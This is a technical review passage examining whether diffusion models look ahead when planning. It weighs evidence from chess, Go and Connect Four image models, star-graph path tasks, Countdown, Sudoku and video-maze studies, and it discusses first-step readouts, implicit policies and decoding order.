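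Razlighi and colleagues checked this on 1,000 test puzzles. For each square, they compared the strength of the tint in the one-step picture with how often eight full samples used that square. The correlation was 0.95 for origin squares and 0.93 for destinations. Most squares are unmarked in both, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, but the match is still close.

### Reading the average

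Because the readout picks the bluest and the reddest square separately, it can combine halves of different moves. Suppose the model gives 0.40 to a rook move from a4 to h4, 0.35 to a queen move from d1 to d5 and 0.25 to a queen move from d1 to g4. The bluest square is d1, at 0.60, and the reddest is h4, at 0.40. A queen can't move from d1 to h4, so the readout fails. This can't happen when one move has more than half the probability. Based on the model's estimated probabilities, it should have happened on 40 of the 1,000 puzzles, but it happened on only five of those 40. The network therefore evidently matches origins with destinations better than simple averaging would.

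In the three-move example from earlier, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose these are *calibrated*, meaning that over many such positions A is right half of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Reading the strongest mark always gives A and is right 50% of the time. A full sample is right only when the model happens to draw the move that is correct on that board:

$$0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38.$$

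Sampling in proportion to calibrated probabilities never beats choosing the most probable move, because $\sum_m\pi_m^2\le\max_m\pi_m$. The two are equal when all moves with nonzero probability are equally probable. Sampling is better for producing candidates. In the example, at least one of eight full samples is right about 95% of the time.

The chess results have the same order:

| Readout | Image model | Video model |
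|---|---|---|
| One full sample | 56.0% | 56.4% |
| One step | 62.5% | 63.9% |
| Most common move in eight full samples | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| Any of eight full samples | 85.4% | 86.6% |

The vote does slightly better than one step, but for the image model it takes 160 network passes instead of one. The last row can't be used to play, since picking the right sample requires knowing the answer. It also benefits from having eight guesses, as eight different random legal moves would contain the answer up to 44% of the time. Eight one-step pictures from the image model contain it 69.2% of the time, only a little more often than one does, because the pictures are nearly identical.

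### Scoring moves by how well they denoise

Razlighi and colleagues also measured the distribution $\pi$ without sampling. For each legal move, they drew the move onto the board, added noise to the picture and recorded the network's prediction error. They call the resulting distribution the *implicit policy*.

The error measures probability because of a simple identity. For a noisy picture $z$ made from move $m$, the correct prediction is $(z-I_m)/\sigma$, while the network's prediction can be written as $(z-\hat{x}_0)/\sigma$. The squared difference is

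$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\lVert I_m-\hat{x}_0\rVert^2,$$

the distance between the move's picture and the model's own estimate. In the three-move example at $\sigma=1$, where each move tints one square, A has an error of 0.38, B 0.78 and C 0.98. The more probable the move, the smaller its error.

Razlighi and colleagues used noise levels of 0.8 and 0.9 and averaged the error over eight noise draws, using the same draws for every move. On the first 1,000 test puzzles, the move with the smallest error was correct 67.0% of the time, and the correct move was among the three with the smallest errors 88.1% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the image editor's smallest-error move was correct 6.7% of the time, hardly better than chance. In one position, every knight move gives check but only one wins, and the implicit policy gives that move a probability of 81%. The errors also rank the remaining moves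 in rough agreement with Stockfish.

The comparison of 67.0% with 62.5% slightly favors the scoring method, because the scoring program supplies the legal moves, whereas the ordinary readout can fail by marking an illegal one. Scoring also needs hundreds of passes per position. It still isn't explicit search, because the network never receives the board that a move leads to.

The implicit policy is most useful as a check on the whole account. Razlighi and colleagues set its temperature, which controls how sharply differences in error become differences in probability, to match the moves that full samples chose, without using the answers. If sampling is only a random draw from this distribution, a full sample should be right 55.6% of the time, and the measured figure on these puzzles is 57.1%. A vote over eight samples should reach 64.7%, and it reaches 63.8%. The gap between the top move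 and a full sample should also be largest at middling confidence:

| Probability of the top move | Top move right | Full sample right | Gap | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 39.6% | 30.4% | 9.2 points | 91 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 48.2% | 34.9% | 13.3 points | 228 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 63.8% | 51.3% | 12.5 points | 243 |
| 0.8 and above | 84.2% | 77.5% | 6.7 points | 438 |

The gap is indeed largest between 0.4 and 0.8. The model is somewhat overconfident, since its probabilities imply the top move should be right 71.4% of the time. Still, this pattern would be hard to get if the later steps were correcting the first guess by looking further ahead.

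### Training only on pure noise

If the first denoising step makes the decision, the model should not need training on other noise levels to make it. Razlighi and colleagues tested this on Connect Four, where players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. They trained a second image model on the same positions for the same number of training steps, but only at $\sigma=1$. At that level the task is plain regression: the network takes a board as input and predicts the average picture of the best move.

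Both models were tested on 1,000 hard positions with no immediate win or threat. A move counted as correct if it kept a won position won or a drawn position drawn. After one denoising step, the model trained only on pure noise chose a correct move 83.5% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the normally trained model. A rule that wins or blocks immediately when possible and otherwise plays near the center scored 60.4%.

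The pure-noise model's outputs are less varied. Eight of them include a correct move on 83.9% of the positions, compared with 94.4% for eight full samples from the normal model. This experiment is still the best single piece of evidence for the view, because the pure-noise model otherwise does better, even though it never practiced refining a half-finished move. But the experiment covers only one small game, and it removes denoising only from the fine-tuning, since both models started from an image editor that had learned by denoising.

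DiffuSearch gave the opposite result. When Ye and colleagues trained a network to predict the whole line at once, which is roughly the masked counterpart of training on pure noise, accuracy fell by half. The likely reason is that their target contained about 250 tokens of future boards and moves, most of which are hard to predict from the current board alone, while the Connect Four target was a single move. Partly filled lines may give a network easier examples for learning how moves and boards fit together. If so, denoising is useful in training, which is compatible with the view that it does little during play.

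### The same argument for masked diffusion

Razlighi and colleagues worked with images, but much the same reasoning applies to DiffuSearch. This extension is an inference from how masked models train, and it assumes a near-ideal network.

*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) shows that the ideal masked denoiser gives each blank the exact probabilities of its token given the visible tokens. This works because masking never changes the tokens it leaves visible, and because the choice of which tokens to hide doesn't depend on what they are. When everything after the board $s$ is blank, the first pass of an ideal network would therefore give each first move $a$ its total probability $p(a\mid s)$, the sum over futures that Ye and colleagues call intractable. Training performs this sum over many lines, each showing one move with one future. When the future is blank, every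 line that begins with a given move raises that move's probability, however the line continues.

For an ideal network, later steps can't improve on this. Suppose the program fills in the future $z$ first, one token at a time, sampling from the network's probabilities, and fills in the move last. Over many runs, the move still has the distribution

$$\sum_z p(z\mid s)\,p(a\mid z,s)=p(a\mid s).$$

In the earlier example, a quiet move had a probability of 0.6 and a check 0.3. If the model happens to sample the future that follows the check, the check becomes almost certain. But this happens in 30% of runs, so the model still plays the check 30% of the time. The higher confidence comes from a random draw, which adds no information about the position.

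Filling several blanks at once is less accurate, because the network predicts each blank separately. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) gives a toy example in which the first blank has a 55% chance of being A and 45% of being A′, and the second has a 69% chance of being B and 31% of being B′. These probabilities could be correct even if A′ and B′ never occurred together, yet filling both blanks independently would produce that pair 14% of the time. The same problem affects a complete line of play and the image model's two colored squares, but not DiffuSearch's next move, which is a single token.

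The weak point of this view is its assumption that the network is near-ideal. DiffuSearch matches Stockfish's move 41% of the time with 10,000 training games, so it is far from ideal. For a limited network, it might be easier to guess a likely reply first and then the move that prepares for it. Each extra pass would then do computation that doesn't fit in one pass. The mathematics can't rule this out, because it assumes an ideal network, which by definition needs no further computation. DiffuSearch is also trained little on answering from blanks alone, since its training loss gives fully blank lines so little weight.

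Some of Ye and colleagues' own results do point to work within a pass. They varied the number of layers in DiffuSearch and in the network that predicts only the next move, with 10,000 training games:

| Layers | DiffuSearch | Next-move network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.97% | 21.92% |
| 2 | 26.61% | 23.28% |
| 4 | 36.49% | 23.05% |
| 8 | 41.31% | 22.10% |
| 16 | 42.87% | 21.55% |

With one layer, DiffuSearch does worse than a network that makes a single pass, so repeated denoising doesn't make up for shallow passes. Ye and colleagues also found that adding denoising steps helped much less than adding layers. But the extra steps did help, which is a problem for the view, and the effect of the number of steps needs closer study across tasks.

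### Chess networks that never denoise

Razlighi and colleagues cite the search-free chess transformer as a precedent. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues solves 95.4% of their puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero using 400 simulations per move. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in its training data, so recall can't explain the result. Search was used only beforehand, when Stockfish labeled the training positions, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor thread.

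Ruoss and colleagues also varied the depth of a small network while holding its number of parameters constant. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with 16. The drop at four layers is unexplained. They suggest that a transformer may learn to compute iteratively across its layers. Look-ahead inside a single pass would require this, but greater depth could also help a network recognize more complicated patterns.

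The comparison is loose because these networks score each legal move separately, while the image model produces its output directly. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network to name the best move directly, it solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for one that scored moves. Part of the difference comes from the amount of data, since every position supplies about 30 scored moves but only one best move. With equal amounts of data, the scoring network was still about 250 Elo points stronger. It learns from bad moves as well as good ones, whereas the image model isn't trained on bad examples.

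Playing without search also has a characteristic weakness in completely won positions, where many moves get the top score and the network may start one mating sequence and then switch to another. In one game it chose a mate in five over a mate in three, with no guarantee that it would follow through. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. Search also still does better on puzzles, where Leela Chess Zero with 400 simulations solves 99.6%.

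Razlighi and colleagues tested more directly whether denoising is needed by training classifiers on one million of the same puzzles. Each classifier processes the board picture through DINOv2, a vision network whose weights stay fixed, and picks a move in one pass. One version has a generic output with a separate label for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares. The other has an output designed for chess, which scores each pair from the features at its two squares.

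| Model, one million puzzles | Passes over the puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, generic output | 1 | 21.8% |
| Classifier, generic output | 8 | 50.0% |
| Classifier, chess-specific output | 8 | 78.5% |
| Image model | 1 | 45.5% |
| Video model, one step | 1 | 50.5% |

The chess-specific classifier beats every usable readout of the image and video models, including those trained on three times as many puzzles. So a network can learn to find these moves without denoising anything, either during training or when choosing a move. The comparison doesn't show that denoising is a handicap, because the classifier trained on its puzzles for eight passes and Razlighi and colleagues report no result for it after one pass.

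After one pass over the data, the image model is well ahead of the generic classifier. Denoising may contribute to this lead, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from those of two other differences. The image model marks its answer on the board itself, and the jump from 50.0% to 78.5% shows how much a spatial output helps. The image model also starts from a different pretrained network.

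Razlighi and colleagues defend drawing the move by pointing out that the same format works for a chess move, a route or a billiard shot without a specially designed output. They also found that drawing can transfer better to unfamiliar layouts. In a maze task, a wall some way down one of two corridors determines the right first step. After 12 passes over the data, classifiers solved every test maze with the familiar layout, but at most 58.0% of mazes whose corridors met at a right angle. The video model, trained to draw the route, solved 94.0% of these.

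### Where the argument stops

The derivation justifies reading a single decision from the first step, but not a whole route, because the average of several routes is usually not a route. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to a straight path through mud and 0.2 to each of three different paths around it. Going around is more probable in total, but the cells of the straight path are marked most strongly in the average. Full sampling settles on one path and then draws it consistently, so the later steps can matter on route tasks even if all of the model's knowledge comes from training.

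The argument also fails when something else steers the sampling. Razlighi and colleagues steered the image model away from moves it had learned to label as losing. With this steering, the first estimate is no longer an average of likely moves, and using fewer steps brings no benefit.

The largest gap concerns what the network does during the pass. The formula $\sum_m\pi(m\mid c)I_m$ holds however the network arrives at $\pi$, whether it recognizes familiar attacking patterns, follows a single line of play through its layers, or compares several lines. The chess evidence supports the claim that one pass makes the decision, but showing that the pass involves look-ahead requires evidence from inside the network, such as the probes for future moves that Razlighi and colleagues trained on its activations. For the video model, the view also implies that changing the drawn continuation should not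 change the first move, which has been tested directly.

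## The view that denoising models avoid look-ahead by solving the problem in an easier order

Both views so far treat the first move as the hard part of a problem and disagree about where the model chooses it. Trainin and colleagues argue that in some planning tasks a masked model can avoid this difficulty. If the task says where a path has to end, the model can fill in the end first and work back to the first step, where only one option still fits.

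### Tracing a path from its goal

Their test task, Star-Path, is the star-graph problem from the first section, with randomly numbered vertices. Take a star with center 12 and three arms:

- 12 – 4 – 31 – 8
- 12 – 27 – 6 – 19
- 12 – 15 – 40 – 22

The model receives the nine edges as a list of pairs, followed by the start, 12, and the goal, 19, and has to write the path 12, 27, 6, 19. Vertex 12 has edges to 4, 27 and 15, and those edges don't show which arm leads to 19. A left-to-right model therefore has to connect 19 to 6 and 6 to 27 inside the network before it can write 27. The rest of the path is easy because an arm has no branches. Working backward from the goal is easy throughout, however long the arms are, because each step requires looking up only one edge. The number 19 occurs in only one edge, which leads to 6. The other edge at 6 leads to 27, and the other edge at 27 leads to 12.

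Trainin and colleagues trained an autoregressive transformer and a masked diffusion transformer, each with 12 layers and about 21.5 million parameters. Both learned to reproduce the whole sequence, including the list of edges. A program generated new examples throughout training, so neither model could memorize graphs. Training ended when a model got more than 95% of complete paths right in ten consecutive checks, or after 50 million examples. The test set contained 20,000 problems.

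The autoregressive model needed steeply more examples as the graphs grew, and one run on a star with two arms of ten vertices never converged. The diffusion model's needs grew much more slowly. When it filled in one blank per step, it worked from the goal back to the center. Three variants of the task show what its advantage depends on:

| Task | Output | Diffusion model's advantage |
|---|---|---|
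| Full path | Every vertex from center to goal | Large, and growing with the graph |
| Reversed path | Every vertex from goal to center | Little or none |
| Junction only | The first vertex after the center | Little or none |
| Hinted path | Every vertex, with the first step given | Little or none |

The junction-only task is the most informative because it leaves no easier order to exploit. On this task, the diffusion model needs about as many examples as the autoregressive one, so denoising doesn't in itself make a network better at the junction choice. The task also removes the blanks that could have served as workspace and any training on the vertices in between, so the result doesn't prove that order is the whole explanation. But together with the goal-to-center order, it makes a strong case for that explanation.

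The training curves are also consistent with this view. The diffusion model's accuracy rises in a single jump, while the autoregressive model's rises in two jumps separated by a long plateau. The first of these two jumps coincides with the diffusion model's jump. Trainin and colleagues think that both models learn to follow single edges at that point, and that the autoregressive model still has to learn to combine those edges to choose a path at the junction.

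A two-sided star graph tests whether the model had just learned to write backward. It has one junction near the start and another near the goal, so working back from the goal still requires choosing a branch. But the task names a vertex in the middle of the path, and there are no branches to choose between in either direction from there. The diffusion model learned to start in the middle and fill in the path outward.

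The two models also represent the graph differently. Trainin and colleagues measured how well the activations for vertices in the edge list cluster by distance from the center. In the autoregressive model, this clustering persists deep into the network, as if the model stored the layout of the whole star. In the diffusion model, the clustering is weak in every layer, while information about which vertex is which lasts longer, as following single edges would require. However, they examined only the edge list, so the diffusion model could still store distance information in the blanks.

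The model becomes much less accurate when it speeds up generation by filling in too many blanks per step. On paths of 20 vertices, it gets 99.96% of positions right with one blank per step, 99.57% with two, 75.6% with four and 35.6% with eight. At four blanks per step, accuracy in the middle of the path is about 45% to 50%. The star in this test has two arms, so this is roughly what a model would score if it knew how far along a vertex should be but guessed the arm. The denoising steps clearly help solve the problem here, unlike in the chess puzzles that Razlighi and colleagues' image model solves best in one step.

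Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model found an efficient shortcut and did not learn to look ahead. Whether that is right depends somewhat on what "look ahead" means. If it means using a later state to choose the current move, the model does that when it picks 27 because it has already written 6. But it didn't have to predict where the path would go, since the goal was in its input, and it never compared the arms.

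On this task, the autoregressive model is the better example of learned look-ahead. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan reported in 2024 that such models only guess at the junction. Trainin and colleagues later found that they can learn to choose correctly if training also rewards them for predicting the edge list and includes far more examples, up to 50 million instead of 200,000. Such a model writes its choice at the junction before the rest of the path, so it must have worked out the correct arm internally.

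### Hard tokens and easy contexts

An older explanation for diffusion's success on such tasks emphasizes training more than the order of generation. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) start from what they call *subgoal imbalance*. A left-to-right model can predict some tokens almost by copying, but others depend on what comes much later in the sequence and may take vastly more data to learn.

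The path task has one distracting path, and its *planning distance* is the number of nodes the model has to look past to see which branch leads to the goal. The task is symmetrical, so writing the path backward makes the long distances easy and the short ones hard. With 50,000 training examples, a left-to-right model with six million parameters solved only distances of 0 and 1, and a right-to-left model solved only 4 and 5. A diffusion model of the same size solved every distance. Autoregressive models with up to 1.5 billion parameters still failed on some distances, although a fine-tuned LLaMA model with seven billion solved them all.

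Working from both ends could explain this result, because each end may lead to the fork without requiring a choice. But Ye and colleagues offer another explanation. During training, a masked model learns to predict the same hard token in many contexts. The prediction is easy in some of them because neighboring tokens are visible, and what the model learns there may carry over to harder contexts. In support of this, they found that the diffusion model had a lower loss than the autoregressive model on a token with a planning distance of 3, even when all later tokens were masked. Both models then have the same information, so the order of filling in tokens cannot explain the difference.

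This doesn't contradict the junction-only result, because that model never trained on the rest of the path and had no easy contexts to learn from. Denoising could help both by providing easy contexts during training and by allowing an easy order during generation.

Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, gives some idea of how much each contributes. The player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 97, 38, 3 and 17, for instance, one can make 14 with 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42 and 42 / 3 = 14. The first subtraction is only useful because of what follows. Ye and colleagues trained models with 85 million parameters on 500,000 problems:

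| Model | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 45.8% | 5.1% |
| Diffusion, one denoising step | 75% | 12.7% |
| Diffusion, full procedure | 91.5% | 46.6% |

With one step, the model fills in every blank at once, so it can't benefit from solving the problem in an easier order. It still keeps about two-thirds of its lead on problems with four numbers, but less than a fifth on problems with five. Most of the benefit on the four-number problems therefore seems to come from training or from computation within a single pass. Filling in the blanks in random order also lowers the score on these problems by only about six points.

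The autoregressive model's mistakes are typical of poor planning. Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and a target of 87, it writes 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, then 11 + 64 = 87. After the first two equations it can no longer reach the target, and it gives the last sum as 87 when the correct answer is 75. Nearly half of its final equations contain an arithmetic error, compared with 0.2% of its first ones.

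Part of the diffusion model's score comes from a change to the loss. Ye and colleagues multiply each token's loss by $\alpha(1-p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the true token. With $\beta=2$, a token at $p=0.1$ gets 81 times the weight of one at $p=0.9$, so training concentrates on the hard tokens. In their best setup, this weighting raised accuracy on four-number problems from 87.0% to 91.5%.

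### When the order matters most

Order has a much larger effect in Sudoku. A puzzle usually has a few cells where only one digit fits, and filling them in determines others. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained a masked model with six million parameters on such puzzles and changed only the order in which it filled in the blanks.

They compared random order with two rules. The *top-probability* rule fills in the cell whose best digit has the highest probability. The *margin* rule fills in the cell whose best digit has the largest lead in probability over the second best. Suppose one cell has probabilities of 0.49 and 0.48 for its two leading digits, and another has 0.45 and 0.10. The top-probability rule picks the first cell, even though its two leading digits are almost equally likely, while the margin rule picks the second.

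| Model and order | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Masked, random | 6.88% | 3.62% |
| Masked, top probability | 18.51% | 9.44% |
| Masked, margin | 89.49% | 49.88% |
| Autoregressive, taught a good order | 87.18% | 32.57% |

The autoregressive model had seven times as many parameters, and its training data included a good order for solving each puzzle. Without those orders, it solved 9.73% of the puzzles. The masked model's own probabilities contained enough information to find a good order.

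This bears on the argument that later denoising steps can't improve a decision. For an ideal masked network, every order gives the same distribution of outputs, as Kim and colleagues also show. The jump from 6.88% to 89.49% shows that a real network can fall far short of this ideal. Kim and colleagues trace the problem to training, which asks the network to fill in every possible combination of blanks. Some combinations are infeasible to fill in, much as recovering a password from a code can be infeasible even when computing the code from the password is easy. A good order avoids those combinations.

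The jump is large partly because a grid with even one wrong digit counts as a failure. If a model filled in 50 blanks and got each one right 95% of the time independently, it would solve only about 8% of grids. The effect on a single decision, like a chess move, could be much smaller.

Solving easy steps first also doesn't fully explain the results on harder puzzles. Seven fixed strategies are enough to solve every training puzzle. The harder ones require trial and error or a strategy the model never saw, yet the masked model solves half of them, even though it can't change a digit after placing it. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 72.41% accuracy on these puzzles for a newer model of the same size. Either these networks generalize well from simpler deductions, or they do something more demanding within a pass.

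### Planning tests for large diffusion models

The small models in these experiments train on a single kind of puzzle. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether the advantage extends to general language models by giving several models a few worked examples and no special training. The tasks were Countdown, Sudoku and trip planning, where a model arranges visits to several cities around the available flights. One of the models was LLaDA, the eight-billion-parameter masked model that Nie and colleagues trained.

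| Model | Type | Countdown | Sudoku | Trip planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 16.0% | 81.0% | 17.8% |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 13.2% | 46.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 6.2% | 21.0% | 3.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | Autoregressive | 3.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

The comparison between Dream and Qwen2.5 is the most useful, because Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights. But Dream then trained on another 580 billion tokens, so the change to diffusion isn't the only difference between the models. The sample Sudoku is also small, with a four-by-four grid.

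Later results are mixed. Trainin and colleagues tested Dream and DiffusionGemma, a 2026 model from Google DeepMind, against three autoregressive models. The diffusion models led on Countdown and Sudoku, and DiffusionGemma did best. It scored poorly on trip planning, largely because the scoring program couldn't read its answers. But *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) found no difference between the chat versions of LLaDA and LLaMA 3.1 on Countdown with three numbers. Giving both models the same written plans raised both scores by 12.1 points.

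Training on the task often matters more than the type of model. In Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), DiffusionGemma solves none of the Sudoku puzzles in a public collection before fine-tuning and 84.4% afterward, while its average number of denoising steps falls from about 41 to 11. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists similar gains from reinforcement learning, which raised LLaDA's score from 27.7% to 94.0% on Sudoku and from 16.8% to 70.7% on Countdown.

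An example from Google DeepMind shows a denoising model using an easier order in ordinary text. The prompt asks for the value of $7\times(\sqrt{111+10}-3)-9^2$, with the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which DiffusionGemma derives, writes −1 and then identifies the error while working through the steps. DiffusionGemma's provisional answer is also −1 at first, then −15, and finally the correct −25 as it fills in the calculation below. It can revise its answer because its training corrupts text with random tokens instead of blanks.

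Outside such cases, being free to choose the order seems to help little. DiffusionGemma scores 69.1% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition when it generates by diffusion and 84.2% when the same weights are used to generate text from left to right. Gemma 4 scores 88.3%. Google DeepMind attributes part of the gap to training that favored speed. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested eight diffusion models on 58 benchmarks and found that the models still trail comparable autoregressive ones. A model with 100 billion parameters stayed close to left-to-right order in mathematics, reasoning and code, but tended to fill in the easier cells first in Sudoku. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) reports that the reasoning problems a diffusion model can solve in free order are mostly a subset of those it can solve from left to right.

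### How much of this applies to chess

The Star-Path prompt includes the goal, but a chess position doesn't show how the game should end, and many wins don't end in checkmate within the next few moves. In the knight sacrifice on g6, a masked model could fill in the rook's mate on h4 first and work back to the knight move, but it would already have to predict from the current board that this mate is possible. That prediction is itself look-ahead, so working backward in chess would still depend on look-ahead. Trainin and colleagues leave open whether diffusion models have an advantage when a task has no fixed point to start from.

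One of their experiments resembles the situation in chess. The model generated a ten-vertex path in two blocks of five, so it had to finish the first half before starting the second. It filled in the first block from the center outward and only the second block backward. A chess model that generates four moves is in a situation similar to the first block, since the game usually continues past those moves.

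The opponent creates a deeper difference. A path is correct if each edge exists. A first move $a_1$ wins only if White has an answer to everything Black can do:

$$\exists a_1\;\forall b_1\;\exists a_2:\ \text{White wins}.$$

Suppose a queen move leads to mate if Black takes a pawn, but loses the queen if Black doesn't. Tracing back from the mate leads to the queen move just as easily as tracing back from 19 leads to 27, but the move is a blunder. Working backward in chess is reliable only if it covers every reply. Training on Stockfish's lines helps because the replies in them are good, but then the network avoids the blunder through its learned judgment rather than through the order in which it fills in the line.

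The analogy works best when the opponent has no choice. After the knight move to g6, Black's pawn has to take, so only one line matters. Many puzzles are forcing in this way, which makes them more like paths than ordinary positions are.

Small, local steps are also useful in chess. A move is easy to infer from the boards before and after it, much as a vertex on an arm is easy to infer from its neighbor. This may be why DiffuSearch needs the intermediate boards, and its easy-first decoding lets it fill in parts of those boards before choosing a move. But while the model can look up the edges of a graph in a list, it has to predict the future boards, and a wrong board would make a wrong move just as easy to infer.

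An easier order can't explain the results of the image model or of Ruoss and colleagues' networks, because they have no later moves to fill in first. Order could matter for the chess model DiffuSearch, and a simple change to its decoding would test whether it does. Forcing the model to fill in its next move before any future board would remove whatever it gains from working backward, without changing its trained weights or its workspace of blanks.

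## Whether later denoising steps improve the decision

A search program usually plays better the longer it runs. It gains most in positions where a good move looks bad at first, and it sometimes drops the move it had ranked first after finding a refutation. If look-ahead builds up across denoising steps, diffusion models should show the same patterns when they take more steps. If they don't, the later steps are probably doing something other than looking ahead. Finding these patterns wouldn't prove that a model searches, though, since extra steps also help a masked model that merely fills in the easy blanks first.

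### Several paths in one estimate

The main evidence for a search across steps comes from what models generate partway through denoising. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied video generators on mazes, tic-tac-toe, rotating shapes and similar puzzles in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*. Their main model is a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, fine-tuned on reasoning videos, which generates about 100 frames in 50 denoising steps. Because a half-denoised video is mostly noise, they examined the model's estimate of the clean video at each step.

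In one maze, the early estimates show a robot taking an upper and a lower route at once, then the lower route grows stronger and the upper one disappears. In tic-tac-toe, several winning cells light up before one remains. Other estimates overlay incompatible answers, such as an L-shaped piece in every rotation. Wang and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which extends many paths in parallel, and say the model prunes the weaker paths as it goes. They inspected 200 examples by hand and found several candidates in 72% of them. Most of the others were simpler tasks in which the estimates went straight to an answer.

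They also describe corrections, such as a video in which the first estimate shows a rotated stack with the wrong number of cubes and later steps fix both the number and the arrangement. But these are individual examples, and steps that changed answers at random would also turn some wrong answers into right ones. To judge whether later steps improve the decision, one would also need to know how often they turn right answers into wrong ones.

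In the causal test, Wang and colleagues added noise in two ways. They replaced every frame with fresh noise at a single denoising step, or they replaced a single frame with noise at every step. The first method reduced the model's benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3, and the second reduced it much less. Humans score 0.974 on the same scale. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning runs along the denoising steps rather than from frame to frame as earlier work had supposed.

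The network can restore a single noisy frame from its neighbors, but replacing every frame with noise erases everything the model has produced so far. A model that fixed its answer at step 5 and spent the other 45 steps on drawing would also fail when every frame is replaced. The result shows that the noisy video carries the answer from step to step, but it doesn't show that later steps improve the answer. The model was most sensitive to noise around steps 20 to 30, which Wang and colleagues take as the point where it has nearly reached its conclusion. Noise added earlier may do less damage simply because it leaves more steps for producing a new answer.

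Two of their other experiments suggest that the decision depends heavily on the first pass. In an object-picking task, they replaced one layer's activations with those from a run on a different scene, during the first step only. Replacing a single middle layer's activations could make the model pick the other object. They also averaged the activations of ten middle layers over three noise draws, again only at the first step, and the score rose from 0.685 to 0.716. They attribute the gain to the average preserving more candidate paths. An equally plausible explanation is that the first pass already favored the right answer and the noise sometimes obscured it. The effect isn't very stable, since averaging over six draws lowered the score to 0.675.

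The paper's closest test of varying the number of steps is a four-step version, which scored 0.605. But this version also blended two sets of fine-tuned weights, one for reasoning and one for speed, each at half strength, so the weaker reasoning weights could explain some or all of the drop.

### Why candidates fade

An uncertain denoiser should show several candidates in its early estimates even if it never compares them, because its best estimate is an average of the possible outputs. Their later fading doesn't require a search either. Once the noisy picture $x_\sigma$ contains some signal, the ideal estimate gives the picture $I_m$ of candidate $m$ the weight

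$$w_m\propto\pi_m\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_\sigma-(1-\sigma)I_m\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\pi_m$ is the candidate's probability before denoising starts, and the exponential measures how well the candidate fits the noisy picture. Suppose an upper route starts at 0.6 and a lower one at 0.4. If the noisy picture by chance fits the lower route six times as well, the weights become 0.6 and 2.4, so the lower route's probability rises to 80%. The next step moves the picture toward this estimate, and the new picture fits the lower route even better. The upper route disappears, although the formula has no term for where either route leads.

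Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that the candidates make sense as answers, unlike ordinary blur, and that the reasoning-tuned model shows more of them than general video generators do. But an average of sensible answers also looks like several sensible answers, and fine-tuning on puzzles makes such answers more probable, so both observations fit either account.

A better test is to compare how often each candidate becomes the final output with its strength in the first estimate. The two should roughly match if denoising only samples. Good candidates should be chosen more often than their initial strength suggests if denoising searches, because later steps would rule out other candidates because of their flaws.

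Razlighi and colleagues have the data for this comparison. They drew 16 full samples for each of 1,000 positions in Go and Connect Four. In Go, a move counts as correct if it matches the choice of KataGo, a strong engine that searches. The strength of a move's mark in the one-step picture correlated with the share of samples that chose it, at 0.85 in Go and at 0.87 and 0.79 for the two Connect Four models. Such correlations could still hide a small drift toward better moves. A vote over the samples should reveal it, because both the vote and the one-step readout look for the model's favorite move:

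| Model | One step | Vote over full samples |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, image | 63.0% | 63.8% |
| Chess, video | 61.0% | 63.3% |
| Go, image | 32.1% | 29.3% |
| Connect Four, image | 76.4% | 76.0% |
| Connect Four, video | 72.0% | 71.3% |

There is no sign of drift in Go or Connect Four. In chess, the vote is ahead by one or two points, but illegal moves could explain this lead. The image model's two-step pictures are nearly the same as its one-step pictures and mark an illegal move 8.6% of the time. A vote discards most of these failures.

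### How early the answer is fixed

Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, examined the same kind of estimates and reached a very different conclusion. They used the video generators HunyuanVideo-1.5 and the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.2, the latter without any training on mazes. In their main test, an elf crosses a grid to reach a gift and must avoid frozen lakes. They mapped how much motion each estimate showed in each cell and compared this with the map for the finished video, using a similarity score that is 1 when the motion is distributed the same way in both.

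On four-by-four mazes, the average similarity was already 93% after five of Wan2.2's 40 steps. Both generators settled within the first 10–15% of their steps on every maze size. But an average of 93% would still allow half of the runs to change one cell after the fifth step. The shortest route between opposite corners of a four-by-four grid visits seven cells, so two such routes that differ in one cell have a similarity of about 86%.

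Step numbers can also be misleading, because Wan2.2's schedule spends most of its steps at high noise. With the settings Newman and colleagues used, the video is still about 97% noise after five steps. If Wang and colleagues used the same schedule, their sensitive steps, 20 to 30, fall between roughly 88% and 77% noise, so the two papers disagree less about timing than the step numbers suggest.

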